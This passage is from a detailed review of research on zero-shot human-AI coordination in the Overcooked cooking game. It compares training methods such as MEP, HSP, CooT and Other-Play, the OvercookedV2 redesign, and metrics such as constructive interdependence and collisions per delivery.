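where π̄(a) is the average probability, across the population, of taking action a in the current situation. Here α is the weight of the bonus and has nothing to do with prosociality. If four of five agents always turn left at some point and one always turns right, turning left earns a bonus of 0.22α and turning right earns 1.61α. The agents therefore have a reason to do what the others rarely do, as long as it does not cost too much of the score.

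MEP also has the final agent play more games with the partners it does worst with. If it played equally often with all of them, it could raise its average score by focusing on the easy ones.

On Mechanical Turk, the MEP agent had the highest average score of the methods compared and did about as well with people as people did with each other. However, Zhao and colleagues ran new games only for MEP and two related methods, and took the scores for self-play and the small population from the 2019 study.

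All the partners in these methods try, with varying skill, to earn the game's score. Yu, Gao and colleagues point out in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) that people may want something else. They built a kitchen, Distant Tomato, where players can make onion or tomato soup but the tomatoes are farther away. Every partner in a Fictitious Co-Play pool learned to make only onion soup. The agent trained with this pool then put onions into pots that its partner had started filling with tomatoes, which made the soup worthless.

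Hidden-utility self-play (HSP) creates training partners with different preferences. It assigns random positive or negative weights to events such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, then trains one agent to maximize the weighted total while its partner maximizes the real score. It repeats this with many sets of weights and keeps the agents that behave most differently from each other. The final agent trains to maximize the real score with these partners and some from maximum entropy population-based training (MEP).

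The HSP agent earned 278 points in Distant Tomato when its partner was a simple program that only put tomatoes in pots, while the three other agents earned between 16 and 23. The gap was much smaller with 60 human volunteers, who played in five groups, one per kitchen. HSP did about as well as the other agents when people in Distant Tomato chose onions. When a pot already had tomatoes in it, HSP was the only agent that ever added more, and it made about half as many wrong additions as the others. All the agents earned similar scores in two of the three kitchens that had only onions.

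People do seem to differ in the ways these methods assume. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a user study in which people followed several conventions in Overcooked. The best agent had trained with a deliberately varied set of conventions. It was the only one to exceed the average score people reached with an expert human partner, though the difference was barely statistically significant (p = .045).

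Yu and colleagues prove that any fixed policy is the best choice under some hidden reward. In principle, their method can therefore imitate any player who does not adapt, but people do adapt.

### Agents that adjust during play

Three methods from 2026 focus more on adjusting to a partner during play. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) divides the agent into two levels. The upper level chooses one of five or six skills and can switch between them during a game, while the lower level turns the current skill into moves. If the agent is trained only to maximize the score, its skills tend to become identical. To prevent this, the method gives the agent extra reward when the same skill leads to similar situations with different partners and when different skills lead to different situations.

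In a study with 19 people, this agent scored higher than HiPT, an earlier two-level agent, in all five standard layouts. The difference ranged from 14 points (less than one soup) in Coordination Ring to 62 (about three soups) in Asymmetric Advantages. Oddly for a test of teamwork, the agent lost 20 points during training whenever its partner delivered a soup, except in Forced Coordination. This penalty cancelled the shared reward for that soup, so the agent had a reason to make the deliveries itself.

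Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) use a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, in *CooT*. They first created 36 partners with the HSP method and trained a separate agent to work as well as possible with each. The transformer reads records of up to five games with a partner, along with the current situation, and learns to predict what the agent trained for that partner would do. With a new partner, it starts with an empty record and adds each game as it ends, while its network weights stay fixed.

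With unfamiliar simulated partners, the agent improved over roughly the first 15 games. After a sudden change of partner in Coordination Ring, it needed one to six games to reach its usual score with the new partner. Averaged over all kitchens, it scored 57% of what a specialist for each partner would have scored, compared with 44% for HSP.

The researchers then had 36 people play eight games in a row with each of four agents in Coordination Ring. The table compares these results with those from simulated partners in the same kitchen. The imitation agent copies the trained specialists, not people.

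| Agent | Score with simulated partners | Score with people | People who chose it as best |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | 38.3 | 63.5 | 18 |
| MEP | 40.3 | 53.0 | 8 |
| Imitation | 26.2 | 51.0 | 5 |
| HSP | 41.1 | 40.5 | 5 |

HSP had the highest score with simulated partners and the lowest with people. The imitation agent was a distant last with simulated partners but nearly level with MEP with people. At least in this kitchen, scores with simulated partners did not reliably predict how the agents would rank with people. CooT had the highest average score with people, but its scores varied a lot, which makes its lead less certain. People rated it only slightly more adaptive than MEP (3.1 against 2.9), although half of them liked it best.

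The methods so far use training partners whose preferences stay the same throughout a game. *NestRL* trains an agent with partners that adjust to it. Simply letting two adaptive agents learn together does not work, because they develop private signals. In the paper's kitchen, where both players must agree on one of three recipes without talking, agents that had learned together succeeded every time with their training partners but only 19% of the time with others.

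The solution is to train in stages, starting with simple scripted cooks that each stick to one recipe. Several adaptive partners train with these cooks and are then frozen, and the final agent trains with the frozen partners. Freezing stops a partner's network from changing, but the partner can still use its memory to switch recipes in response to the agent. Because the partner cannot learn new signals, the pair cannot invent a code that only they understand.

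With new adaptive partners, the resulting agent succeeded in 82% of games, while agents trained in the usual way on fixed partners succeeded in 35% to 56%. When agents with the usual designs went through the same staged training, they succeeded in 68% to 92%, so most of the benefit came from the training partners rather than the agent's design.

Twenty-five people then played two rounds of five games with this agent and with PACE, an earlier agent that tries to identify its partner's type. They completed the dish in 79.6% of games with the new agent and 52.0% with PACE (p = .024). Their success rate rose during a round with the new agent but stayed flat with PACE. PACE may be a weak baseline, since it had the lowest average score of all the methods Wang, Chuang and colleagues tested with simulated partners.

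### Who does the adapting?

A rising score shows that a pair is learning to work together, but not which of them is changing. The staged training in *NestRL* makes this especially hard to tell. The adaptive partners learned to wait and see which recipe the other cook would choose, so the final agent learned to choose first. It did so in about 80% of games with simulated partners, and the partner usually followed. People may have succeeded with it because an agent that commits early is easy to follow. They rated it more adaptive than PACE, but a partner who is easy to follow might also seem responsive.

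Yu and colleagues raise the same concern about their own study. People told to score as high as possible may adapt to the agent, so the researchers also counted actions such as adding tomatoes to a tomato soup. Another test would be to erase the agent's memory of earlier games before each new one, without telling the participants. If scores still rose over several games, the people would be doing most of the adapting.

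The earlier studies gave neither side much time to adapt. In the experiments by Carroll and colleagues and Strouse and colleagues, nobody played with the same agent more than once in the same kitchen, and each game lasted a minute. Longer sessions might help adaptive agents, or they might close the gap by letting people learn a self-play agent's habits. The CooT study allowed eight games with each agent, about half as many as the CooT agent needed to reach its best level in simulation.

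The studies also covered a limited range of kitchens and participants. The studies of CooT and staged training each tested people in only one kitchen, and Carroll and colleagues trained a separate agent for every layout, so their agents never had to cook in a kitchen they had not trained in. Most participants were strangers paid small sums online, and some had little interest in cooking well. Carroll and colleagues suspect that the people who blocked the agents were trying to find out what would make them fail, and none of these methods trains agents for such partners.

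## Is Overcooked hard because coordination is hard?

Much of the difficulty in the original Overcooked comes from situations the agents never met in training, at least when the partner is another trained agent. Gessler and colleagues argue that this poor state coverage accounts for most failures with new partners. During training, two copies of an agent soon settle into a routine and then mostly see the situations it produces.

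Gessler and colleagues noticed the problem when they played with the agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online. If a person left plates on several counters in Cramped Room, the agents stopped making progress, although they could still complete every step of the recipe. Some stood in a corner, and others kept putting an onion down and picking it up again.

### Failing when no convention is needed

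A low cross-play score can have causes other than conflicting conventions. The agents may have learned the task badly, or each may be unable to handle the situations that the other creates. Gessler and colleagues built the Button Game to show that the second problem alone is enough to cause failure.

Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice presses one of N buttons, which turns on one of 2N light bulbs. If she presses button number a, counting from 0, bulb 2a comes on for a cat and bulb 2a + 1 for a dog. An even-numbered bulb therefore always means a cat. Both players gain 10 points if Bob is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Bob can guess correctly whichever button Alice presses, so they don't need to agree on one beforehand.

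Ten pairs trained in self-play did well with their own partners and failed with others. Each Alice had settled on particular buttons, and her Bob had learned only what the corresponding bulbs meant. Another Bob, trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random, guessed perfectly with every partner.

The game is a variant of an older one in which the players do need a convention. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer et al., 2025) describes a version where Alice can turn a single light on or off without losing points, or give up 3 points to show Bob the pet. Pairs trained together use the light and earn 10 points. But "on" means a cat in some pairs and a dog in others, so two strangers who use opposite codes lose 10 points every time. Strangers do best if Alice shows Bob the pet, which leaves them with 7 points. More practice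 with the light would not help Bob, because the light has no fixed meaning.

### Starting from other pairs' games

Gessler and colleagues then tested which of these games Overcooked resembles. They trained ten agents by ordinary self-play, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), and ten more with the same method but different starting states. To collect these states, they had every agent play with every other and saved every tenth state of the kitchen. They started each of the second group's training games from a random saved state and rebuilt the collection ten times during training.

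An agent in the second group might therefore start in a kitchen that two other agents had left half-finished, with an onion on an unusual counter or both cooks in an unusual place. It still trained only with a copy of itself, and both groups received the same total amount of training.

The table gives average scores in self-play (SP) and cross-play (XP), and the gap between them.

| Layout | SP, ordinary | XP, ordinary | Gap | SP, added states | XP, added states | Gap |
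|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

There was almost no gap in Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages. In the other three layouts, some pairs of ordinary agents failed almost completely, but no pair did after training with the added states. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original Overcooked is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination.

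### How much of the gap remains

The paper's claim that the method nearly closes the gap in every layout is too strong. Adding states reduced the three large gaps from a total of 283 points to 123, a drop of a little over half. In Coordination Ring, the gap fell by only 40%.

On the other hand, the remaining gaps are large partly because self-play scores rose. The new cross-play score is 16 points below what ordinary agents earned with their own copies in Coordination Ring, and 23 points below in Counter Circuit. Some agents in Coordination Ring also found a faster way to cook, which scores about 300 points, while others did not. If half of them scored 225 with their copies and half scored 313, that would match the reported average and spread. If every mixed pair then cooked at the slower agent's pace, cross-play would average about 245. Differences in skill would therefore explain about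 24 points of the 71-point gap, even if no conventions clashed.

Some of the remaining difficulty may well be a real coordination problem. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes efficient play in Coordination Ring as requiring both pots and compatible directions of movement. Two cooks who have practised every position on the loop can still block each other if they prefer opposite directions.

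The experiment also has a design weakness, because all ten agents train on the same collection of added states, which come from games between different agents. Gessler and colleagues say that training only in self-play prevents the agents from forming shared conventions. But if the cooks are moving clockwise in most of the added states, all ten agents get more practice at continuing clockwise, which may make them more alike. A stricter test would train two groups on separate collections and then pair agents across the groups.

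The initial gap also varies between studies. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* also trained ten ordinary PPO agents, and found gaps of 246 in Coordination Ring, 190 in Forced Coordination and 66 in Cramped Room. Gessler and colleagues had found gaps of 118, 61 and 2 in the same layouts. How hard a layout appears therefore depends partly on the training set-up.

A small gap doesn't always mean that agents cooperate well, either. In the same study, agents trained by the maximum entropy method (MEP) had a gap of only 5 points in Forced Coordination, but they scored just 38 with their copies and 43 with others, about two soups in each case. The study's own method, which trains an agent with partners that avoid certain situations, left a gap of 78 in Counter Circuit, but its cross-play score there was 168, about twice the 83 that MEP earned with a gap of 4. The cross-play score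 is a better guide than the gap to how useful an agent would be to a new partner.

Forkel and colleagues found a simpler way to narrow the gap between self-play and cross-play scores. PPO normally includes a small bonus for keeping an agent's choices random during training, so that it keeps exploring. They raised the weight on this bonus to as much as 0.5, whereas earlier work on Overcooked had used at most 0.1. After training, they had each agent always take its most probable action. As the bonus grew, cross-play scores approached self-play scores in all five standard layouts.

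This result fits the claim that the original layouts are not very demanding for pairs of agents, but it does not show why, because the method reduces both possible causes, poor state coverage and arbitrary habits, at once. The bonus makes an agent act more randomly, so it meets more situations. It also discourages arbitrary habits. Forkel and colleagues prove, for a simplified form of learning, that a large enough bonus leads every training run to the same policy, which does not favour one of two equivalent options over the other.

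### Habits that survive broader training

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* gives some evidence that poor state coverage is not the whole explanation. If it were, agents with very broad experience should work well together. The paper examined self-play agents trained across many different kitchens and placed them in the same situation in Counter Circuit. Each held an onion and stood just below the right-hand pot, facing left. Some preferred to move left, and others preferred to turn to the pot and use it.

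This is only one example, and a difference in habits need not cause a failure, since a partner can often cope with a cook who uses the other pot. The paper's second task is more convincing because two agents on a grid earn nothing unless they both reach the same one of two goals and stay there. Self-play agents trained with many goal positions coped well with new positions but did worse with new partners, because they had learned how to reach either goal but not how to settle on the same one as a stranger. When both the positions and the partners were new, they earned about half as much as an agent that had also trained with varied partners.

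### Unfamiliar situations and unfamiliar partners

Carroll and colleagues doubted that their human model helped only by exposing agents to more situations. Gessler and colleagues' results make that explanation more plausible than it seemed in 2019.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) had already tried to test unfamiliar situations separately from unfamiliar partners. They borrowed unit tests from software engineering, where a programmer writes an unusual input and checks that the program handles it correctly. Each test puts an agent in a kitchen situation where the right response is obvious to a person, and checks whether the agent responds that way in time.

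In tests of unfamiliar situations, the right action is the same whoever the partner is. An agent holding the wrong object should put it down, for example, and a finished soup left on a counter needs delivering. In tests of unfamiliar partners, the agent has to adapt to what its partner does. If the partner insists on carrying a soup through a narrow gap, the agent should get out of the way. Some of these partner tests also require memory, because an agent can only tell that its partner has stopped playing by watching for a while.

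No agent trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65%. A hand-written planning program, which picks a task and works out how to do it, passed 86% of the tests of situations and 95% of the tests of partners that did not require memory. The tests were therefore not especially hard for a program with a general method for cooking.

Knott and colleagues also had training games begin from situations in recorded games between people, much as Gessler and colleagues later did with games between agents. This raised scores on both kinds of test, which suggests that some apparent failures to respond to a partner are failures to handle an unfamiliar kitchen. But with a set of 20 simulated partners, the average score stayed level for agents that had trained with an imitation of people and fell for those that had trained with the planning program.

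The results conflict less than they appear to. Agents in this study had already trained with models of people, so they had probably seen more situations than self-play agents do. The tests also use rare situations that may hardly affect an average score. Still, wider state coverage did not help these agents cook more soup with a new partner.

Other failures are harder to classify. *PopGen* (2026) paired agents with scripted cooks that do only part of the job, in a kitchen where someone has to start each pot. One scripted cook filled the pots but never started them. A self-play agent paired with this cook fetched a dish about 22 times per game, but never started a pot and served nothing. This looks like poor state coverage, because a full pot has to be started no matter who the partner is.

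Two of the other scripted cooks only plated and served soup. The self-play agent put no onions in the pots for them, and neither did an agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play, a method that pairs the agent with partners of varying skill. This is closer to a failure of coordination, because the right job depends on what the partner is doing. But the agents may also have failed simply because they had rarely had to load an empty pot themselves.

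People create both kinds of difficulty. They vary more in skill and strategy than agents that share a training method, and Gessler and colleagues accept that Overcooked has been a demanding test with such varied partners. Their experiment paired agents only with other agents. It gives good reason to doubt that a cross-play gap is evidence of clashing conventions, but it does not show that wider state coverage would close the gap when agents play with people.

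### OvercookedV2

Gessler and colleagues built a new version of the game to make coordination necessary. In the original, both players can see the whole kitchen, so neither has information that the other needs. The original also starts the same way every time and has no randomness, so a pair could in principle play perfectly by following a fixed list of moves.

OvercookedV2 changes this in three ways. Each player sees only the area nearby, which in the experiments meant two cells in every direction. The game picks a recipe at random and shows it on an indicator in the kitchen, but in the new layouts only one player can get close enough to see it. Players can also start in random positions. They earn 20 points for a correct dish, as before, and lose 20 for a wrong one. Without this penalty, a cook could ignore the partner and deliver the two possible dishes in turn.

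The layouts fall into three families, each with a simple and a harder version. The families differ in how the player who knows the recipe can communicate it to the other player.

In Grounded Coordination, the informed player can take a small penalty to press a button that shows the partner the recipe. The player can also signal by placing an ingredient on a counter, which carries no penalty, but an unfamiliar partner may not know what it means. Alice faces the same choice between using the light without a penalty and taking a penalty to reveal the pet.

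Test-Time Protocol Formation has no such button, but the game shows players when a delivery is correct. A pair can try a signal, see whether the dish was right, and adjust what they take the signal to mean. No convention fixed in training will work with every stranger, so players have to form one during the game.

In Demo Cook, the players have neither a button nor feedback. The informed player can start cooking, and the partner can work out the recipe from the ingredient the player puts in the pot. People often communicate this way, because the meaning of the action is obvious even to a stranger.

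### Scores in the new layouts

Gessler and colleagues compared ordinary self-play, self-play with the added starting states, Fictitious Co-Play and Other-Play. Other-Play, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020, prevents agents from relying on arbitrary labels. The designer lists the features that could be swapped without changing the game, then swaps them at random during training, separately for each player.

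In the game of ten levers, the method would show each player the nine equal levers in a different random order, so two players who both pull "the fourth" would match only one time in nine. They always match if they both pull the odd one out, so they learn to pull it. In OvercookedV2, the method swaps the names of the two recipe ingredients.

The table gives the self-play score of ordinary agents, followed by each method's score in cross-play.

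| Layout | Ordinary SP | Ordinary XP | Added states XP | Other-Play XP | Fictitious Co-Play XP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, simple | 154 | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded, ring | 164 | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Protocol, simple | 145 | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Protocol, wide | 194 | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo, simple | 172 | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo, wide | about 180 | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

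Ordinary agents cooked well with copies of themselves, but with unfamiliar partners in the simple protocol layout, they averaged about four more wrong dishes than right ones per game. That difference would average zero if a pair guessed the recipe or delivered nothing. In recordings of the games, agents use private signals, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter, then stall or repeatedly deliver the wrong dish when an unfamiliar partner does not recognize the signal.

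The added states made little difference in the harder grounded layout, and cross-play scores stayed below zero in all four grounded and protocol layouts. This supports the claim that these layouts test more than state coverage. In the simple Demo Cook layout, however, the added states tripled the cross-play score, so unfamiliar situations cause much of the difficulty there.

Other-Play scored higher than ordinary self-play in every layout, but it never averaged more than 62 points. Swapping two ingredients does not rule out every private convention, because a pair could still learn that an ingredient on the counter means "cook the other one", which works however the names are swapped. Even when Other-Play removes a bad convention, it may leave the agents with no way to agree on a recipe.

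Fictitious Co-Play was the only method with a positive cross-play score in all six layouts. Its agents also did poorly with copies of themselves, averaging between 22 and 95 points. Gessler and colleagues used eight training runs to produce its practice partners, while Strouse and colleagues had used 32. Gessler and colleagues suggest that a larger population might help.

### Results from 2026

Later work suggests that some of these low scores came from how the agents saw the kitchen. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) returned to the simple Demo Cook layout with twelve training runs per method. Gessler and colleagues had shown each agent its surroundings as a patch on a map of the whole kitchen. Benintendi and colleagues centred the view on the agent instead, and Other-Play's cross-play score was 117, up from 47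 in the earlier work. They attributed the gain to the new view, because agents with the old one had developed extra conventions tied to fixed places on the map.

Ordinary PPO agents reached 104 in their experiments, compared with 36 before, probably for much the same reason. PPO with a larger bonus for randomness reached 125. These gains suggest that the simple Demo Cook layout is less of a pure test of coordination than it seemed, since agents can improve a great deal there without a new way of understanding a partner.

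The highest cross-play score in the study was 132, from a method that shows each agent its partner's attention. Each agent's network calculates a map of how much weight to put on each part of the scene, and the partner receives this map one step later. Training also rewards an agent for attending to the objects its partner will soon attend to. For instance, when an informed cook carries an ingredient to the pot, the shared map can draw the other cook's attention to it.

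The benefit of the shared map is clearer in a simpler game, where two agents had to pick the same one of five cards, with the colours and positions shuffled differently for each agent. Other-Play did no better than chance, because it removed the private conventions without replacing them. Agents from separate training runs picked the same card 82% of the time when they could see each other's attention.

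The method may be hard to use with people, because they do not produce an attention map for the agent to read. An eye tracker might provide something similar, but Benintendi and colleagues tested only artificial partners. They also left the other OvercookedV2 layouts to future work. These include the protocol layouts, where the best method Gessler and colleagues tried averaged only 6 points in the simple version and 23 in the wide one.

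## Does a high Overcooked score mean that the players worked together?

A high Overcooked score shows that two players worked together if the kitchen is one where neither can make soup alone. In other kitchens, one player may have done nearly all the work. The shared score counts soups and does not record who fetched the onions or carried the dish.

Tests with people are hard to interpret because a person can make up for an agent that does little or never adapts. A researcher could check for this by also pairing the agent with a partner that never moves. If the agent scores 100 points with the idle partner and 110 with a person, the person added only half a soup per game on average. This check measures how much the second player added, but not whether the two helped each other.

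### Required and optional cooperation

Zhang and Kambhampati (2014), in *A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning*, studied when a goal needs more than one agent, which they call required cooperation. They prove that determining this is intractable in general, so it can take impractically long for large problems. In a small kitchen, it is enough to check whether one player can reach the onions, the dishes, a pot and the serving area.

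To make and deliver a soup, players need onions, a pot, a dish and a serving counter. In the Forced Coordination layout, neither player can reach all four, so they must cooperate. Cooperation is optional in the Counter Circuit layout, where either player can do every step alone.

Scores are more informative when agents are tested only in layouts where a player working alone scores little. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) uses layouts chosen for this reason, including Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages. Asymmetric Advantages is a less clear case because, in its standard version, each player can reach everything needed for a soup, so dividing the work raises the score but is not strictly necessary.

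Layouts that require cooperation test only whether an agent can work with a partner when it has no alternative. An agent that does so may still ignore its partner when it can complete the task alone.

### Counting how often one player enables the other

Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, propose a measure based on the record of a game instead of its score. They translate each action into STRIPS, a notation for planning problems. STRIPS describes an action by its preconditions, which are the facts that must be true before it can happen, and its effects, which are the facts it makes true or false.

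Suppose Ana passes an onion to Ben across the counter in Counter Circuit.

| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana puts the onion down | Ana holds the onion; the counter is empty | The onion is on the counter | Ana holds the onion; the counter is empty |
| Ben picks it up | The onion is on the counter; Ben's hands are empty | Ben holds the onion | The onion is on the counter; Ben's hands are empty |
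| Ben puts it in the pot | Ben holds the onion; the pot has room | The onion is in the pot | Ben holds the onion |

Ana's action makes it true that the onion is on the counter, and Ben's first action needs that fact. Biswas and colleagues call such a pair of actions an interdependence. In symbols, an action a by one player and a later action b by the other are interdependent if

add(a) ⊆ pre(b),

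where add(a) is the set of facts that a makes true and pre(b) is the set of preconditions of b. Ben's second action does not form another interdependence with his first, because he performs both himself.

An interdependence is constructive if it meets two further conditions. The object must end up in the goal, which here is a soup that someone serves. The exchange must also not loop, so Ana must not get the same onion back unchanged, and Ben must not have held it in that state before.

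If Ben serves the soup, the handover is constructive. If he puts the onion back on the counter and Ana takes it again, the exchange is a loop. If time runs out before anyone serves the soup, the onion never reaches the goal. In the last two cases the players interacted, but the handover is not constructive.

### Agents that ignore onions on the counter

Biswas and colleagues first paired four kinds of agent with a scripted cook in Counter Circuit. The cook kept putting onions on the central counter, and the agent had to pick them up, fill the pot and serve. The agents came from Fictitious Co-Play, MEP, HSP and COLE, a related method that focuses on partners an agent works badly with.

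The COLE agent averaged 36 points and only 0.60 constructive interdependencies per game, compared with 4.425 if both cooks had followed the plan. Those points equal 1.8 soups, or 5.4 onions, so only about one onion in nine arrived through a constructive handover. The MEP agent scored 43 points with 0.83 constructive interdependencies, compared with 6.59 under the plan.

The HSP and Fictitious Co-Play agents used none of the onions they were offered and served no soup, so their score alone would have revealed the problem. The figure for following the plan is also zero for these two agents, so it seems to depend on how many soups a pair actually served, rather than showing the most that two cooperating cooks could achieve.

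The researchers then ran a study in which students played both Counter Circuit and Forced Coordination. The table gives averages per game. "Unused" is the percentage of handovers the student offered that the agent did not take up.

| Agent | Counter Circuit: score | Constructive | Unused | Forced Coordination: score | Constructive | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.89 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.37 | 38% |
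| MEP | 50.0 | 0.92 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.69 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.38 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.05 | 41% |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 22.6 | 0.97 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.06 | 37% |

Score and constructive interdependence were strongly correlated in Forced Coordination (r = 0.81) but only weakly in Counter Circuit (r = 0.19), where differences in one account for about 4% of the variation in the other. A high score in Counter Circuit is therefore a poor indicator of how often the players handed things to each other.

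The strong correlation in Forced Coordination is less informative than it looks because the recipe largely guarantees it. Each soup there needs three onions and a dish passed across the counter, which makes four handovers. For every agent, the average number of constructive interdependencies divided by the average number of soups is almost exactly four. In Counter Circuit, the same ratio is between 0.4 and 0.9, and it is highest for the Fictitious Co-Play agent, which had the lowest score.

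Pairs of agents can earn the same score while playing differently. In the clearest example, agents played Counter Circuit with copies of themselves. The COLE and HSP pairs both scored 120, but the COLE pairs averaged 10.23 constructive interdependencies and the HSP pairs averaged only 1.82.

### Why agents leave onions unused

Biswas and colleagues suggest that agents rarely discover handovers in training when they can also cook alone. Leaving an onion on the counter helps only if the partner picks it up, and a partner that is still learning seldom does. Agents therefore learn to cook separately first, much as agents in grid versions of Stag Hunt may never learn to hunt the stag.

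An agent may also ignore an onion because it rarely saw one on that counter in training. The problem would then be state coverage, and the agent might learn to use the onion without learning anything about its partner.

The percentages of unused handovers probably overstate how often agents turned down help. The study counts every onion placed on the counter as an offer, but people sometimes put an onion down just to free their hands. Even in Forced Coordination, where the agents had to work with the person, 37% to 41% of offers went unused. Some of those objects may have been surplus, or the game may have ended before anyone needed them. The rise to between 70% and 98% in Counter Circuit is still large, and it fits what happened with the scripted cook, which was clearly offering onions.

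### Is a handover a good sign of cooperation?

Two cooks can work well together without passing anything. One can step aside at a narrow corner, or each can take a different pot to stay out of the other's way. The measure, as Biswas and colleagues apply it to Overcooked, counts neither action, so a pair that divides the kitchen sensibly can get the same low count as a pair in which one player ignores the other.

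Making few handovers may also be efficient, because passing onions saves time only if the partner picks them up. When Biswas and colleagues paired four agents with a human proxy in Counter Circuit, the two with the most constructive interdependencies, COLE (7.52) and Fictitious Co-Play (6.02), each scored 100. HSP (4.5) scored 160 and MEP (1.05) scored 140. The two agents that handed over most therefore scored lowest, though four agents are too few to establish a trend.

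The low counts are therefore good evidence that the agents did not use a particular way of working together that people and the scripted cook offered them, but weaker evidence that the agents did not cooperate at all.

The definition covers more than handovers. Biswas and colleagues also apply it to an imagined rescue in a burning house, where a firefighter puts out a fire and a nurse can then treat a victim faster. One person's action creates a condition that the other's action needs, even though no object changes hands. A researcher could do something similar in Overcooked by recording whether each tile is free. Stepping out of a partner's way would then count as enabling the partner's next move. But every step frees a tile, so the researcher would need a rule for deciding which steps helped.

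The rule against loops can also exclude real help. If a nurse gives a colleague a medical kit to hold and then takes it back to treat someone, the exchange is useful but counts as a loop. Biswas and colleagues deal with this by recording why the kit changed hands, which requires the researcher to judge the purpose of each exchange.

The human evidence comes from a small, narrow group. The study recruited 36 students aged 18 to 31 from one university, five of whom took part in a pilot. Nearly two thirds had never played Overcooked, and people who know the game might offer more handovers or give up sooner on an agent that ignores them.

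### Rewarding handovers in training

If agents hand over little because training gives them no reason to, a designer can change the reward. Biswas and colleagues trained agents with three of the methods (Fictitious Co-Play, MEP and HSP) on

score + 0.3 × constructive interdependence.

Over 5 million timesteps, constructive interdependence rose steadily in these agents but barely changed in agents trained on the score alone. The two groups earned similar scores.

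The trial shows that these methods can produce agents that hand things over. The extra handovers did not noticeably increase the amount of soup, which suggests that agents trained on the score alone lost little by working separately. Biswas and colleagues call the experiments preliminary. The results come from training, so they do not show whether people would find the new agents more helpful.

This reward gives an agent an incentive to pass an onion even when the agent could put it in the pot sooner itself. The rule against loops stops the agent from earning the bonus by passing the same onion back and forth, but it doesn't prevent unnecessary single passes. Rewarding handovers directly also makes a high handover count weaker evidence that the agent is responding to its partner's needs.

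### Collisions and deliveries

Other studies measure how smoothly a pair works. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, each participant played 35 one-minute games, one with each of seven kinds of agent in each of the five standard layouts. The researchers counted a collision whenever one player tried to move and the other was in the way. The same agent had the highest scores, the fewest collisions per delivery and the highest ratings for coordination.

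This agreement is partly built in, because the number of deliveries also determines the score. A pair with six collisions and two deliveries has three collisions per delivery. If it makes a third delivery and still collides six times, the figure falls to two, although the players blocked each other just as often. Collisions per minute would avoid this problem. A low collision count can also mean that one player hardly moved.

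The same study counted how often players passed and received objects, and these counts did not consistently rise with the score. E3T, which trains an agent with a partner that sometimes acts at random, averaged 2.6 deliveries per game, with 1.0 passes and 0.7 receipts. GAMMA, which trains with partners generated from a model of earlier play, averaged fewer deliveries (1.4) but more passes (1.4) and receipts (1.2). The study's own method had the most deliveries (2.9) and receipts (2.2), but Fictitious Co-Play had slightly more passes (1.5 against 1.4) with half as many deliveries. These averages combine all five layouts, so they mix handovers that the kitchen required with handovers that the players chose to make.

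Researchers can also record who does which part of the work. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) had people play 20 games of Cramped Room in a row, either with the same person or with an agent trained by self-play. After exclusions, the results cover 18 pairs of people and 23 people who played with the agent.

The pairs of people improved steadily. The teams of a person and an agent did not deliver significantly more soups over time, but the person made a growing share of the deliveries. The score therefore did not reflect a change in how the work was divided. McDonald and Gonzalez think the people in these teams probably kept learning, but that this had little effect on the total because the agent could do most of the task alone.

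People can make a growing share of the deliveries without doing more of the work. Each soup takes nine interactions. Six are picking up three onions and putting them in the pot, and three are fetching a dish, filling it and delivering it. Someone who does only the three dish steps for every soup makes all the deliveries but performs a third of the interactions. To measure each player's contribution, a researcher would have to count all nine interactions, and preferably the walking too.

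### What participants say about their partners

Participants can report things that these counts miss, but their answers depend on the question. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* asked people whether they and the AI "coordinated well as a team". People who have just delivered many soups may agree because the game went well, so the rating would follow the score even if they and the AI had hardly worked together.

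More specific questions reduce this risk. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* asked 73 people whether the agent adapted to them, whether it often got in their way and whether it was frustrating. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) asked people about trust, satisfaction and workload after four-minute games. The workload question is especially useful when one player may be doing most of the cooking, because a person who makes up for a passive agent may report a heavy workload even after a high-scoring game.

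In the CooT study, Wang and colleagues had participants rank the agents by how well they felt each one cooperated. A ranking forces people to choose between agents they might otherwise rate alike, but the top-ranked agent may still be a poor partner. Strouse and colleagues found that preferences can also differ from scores.

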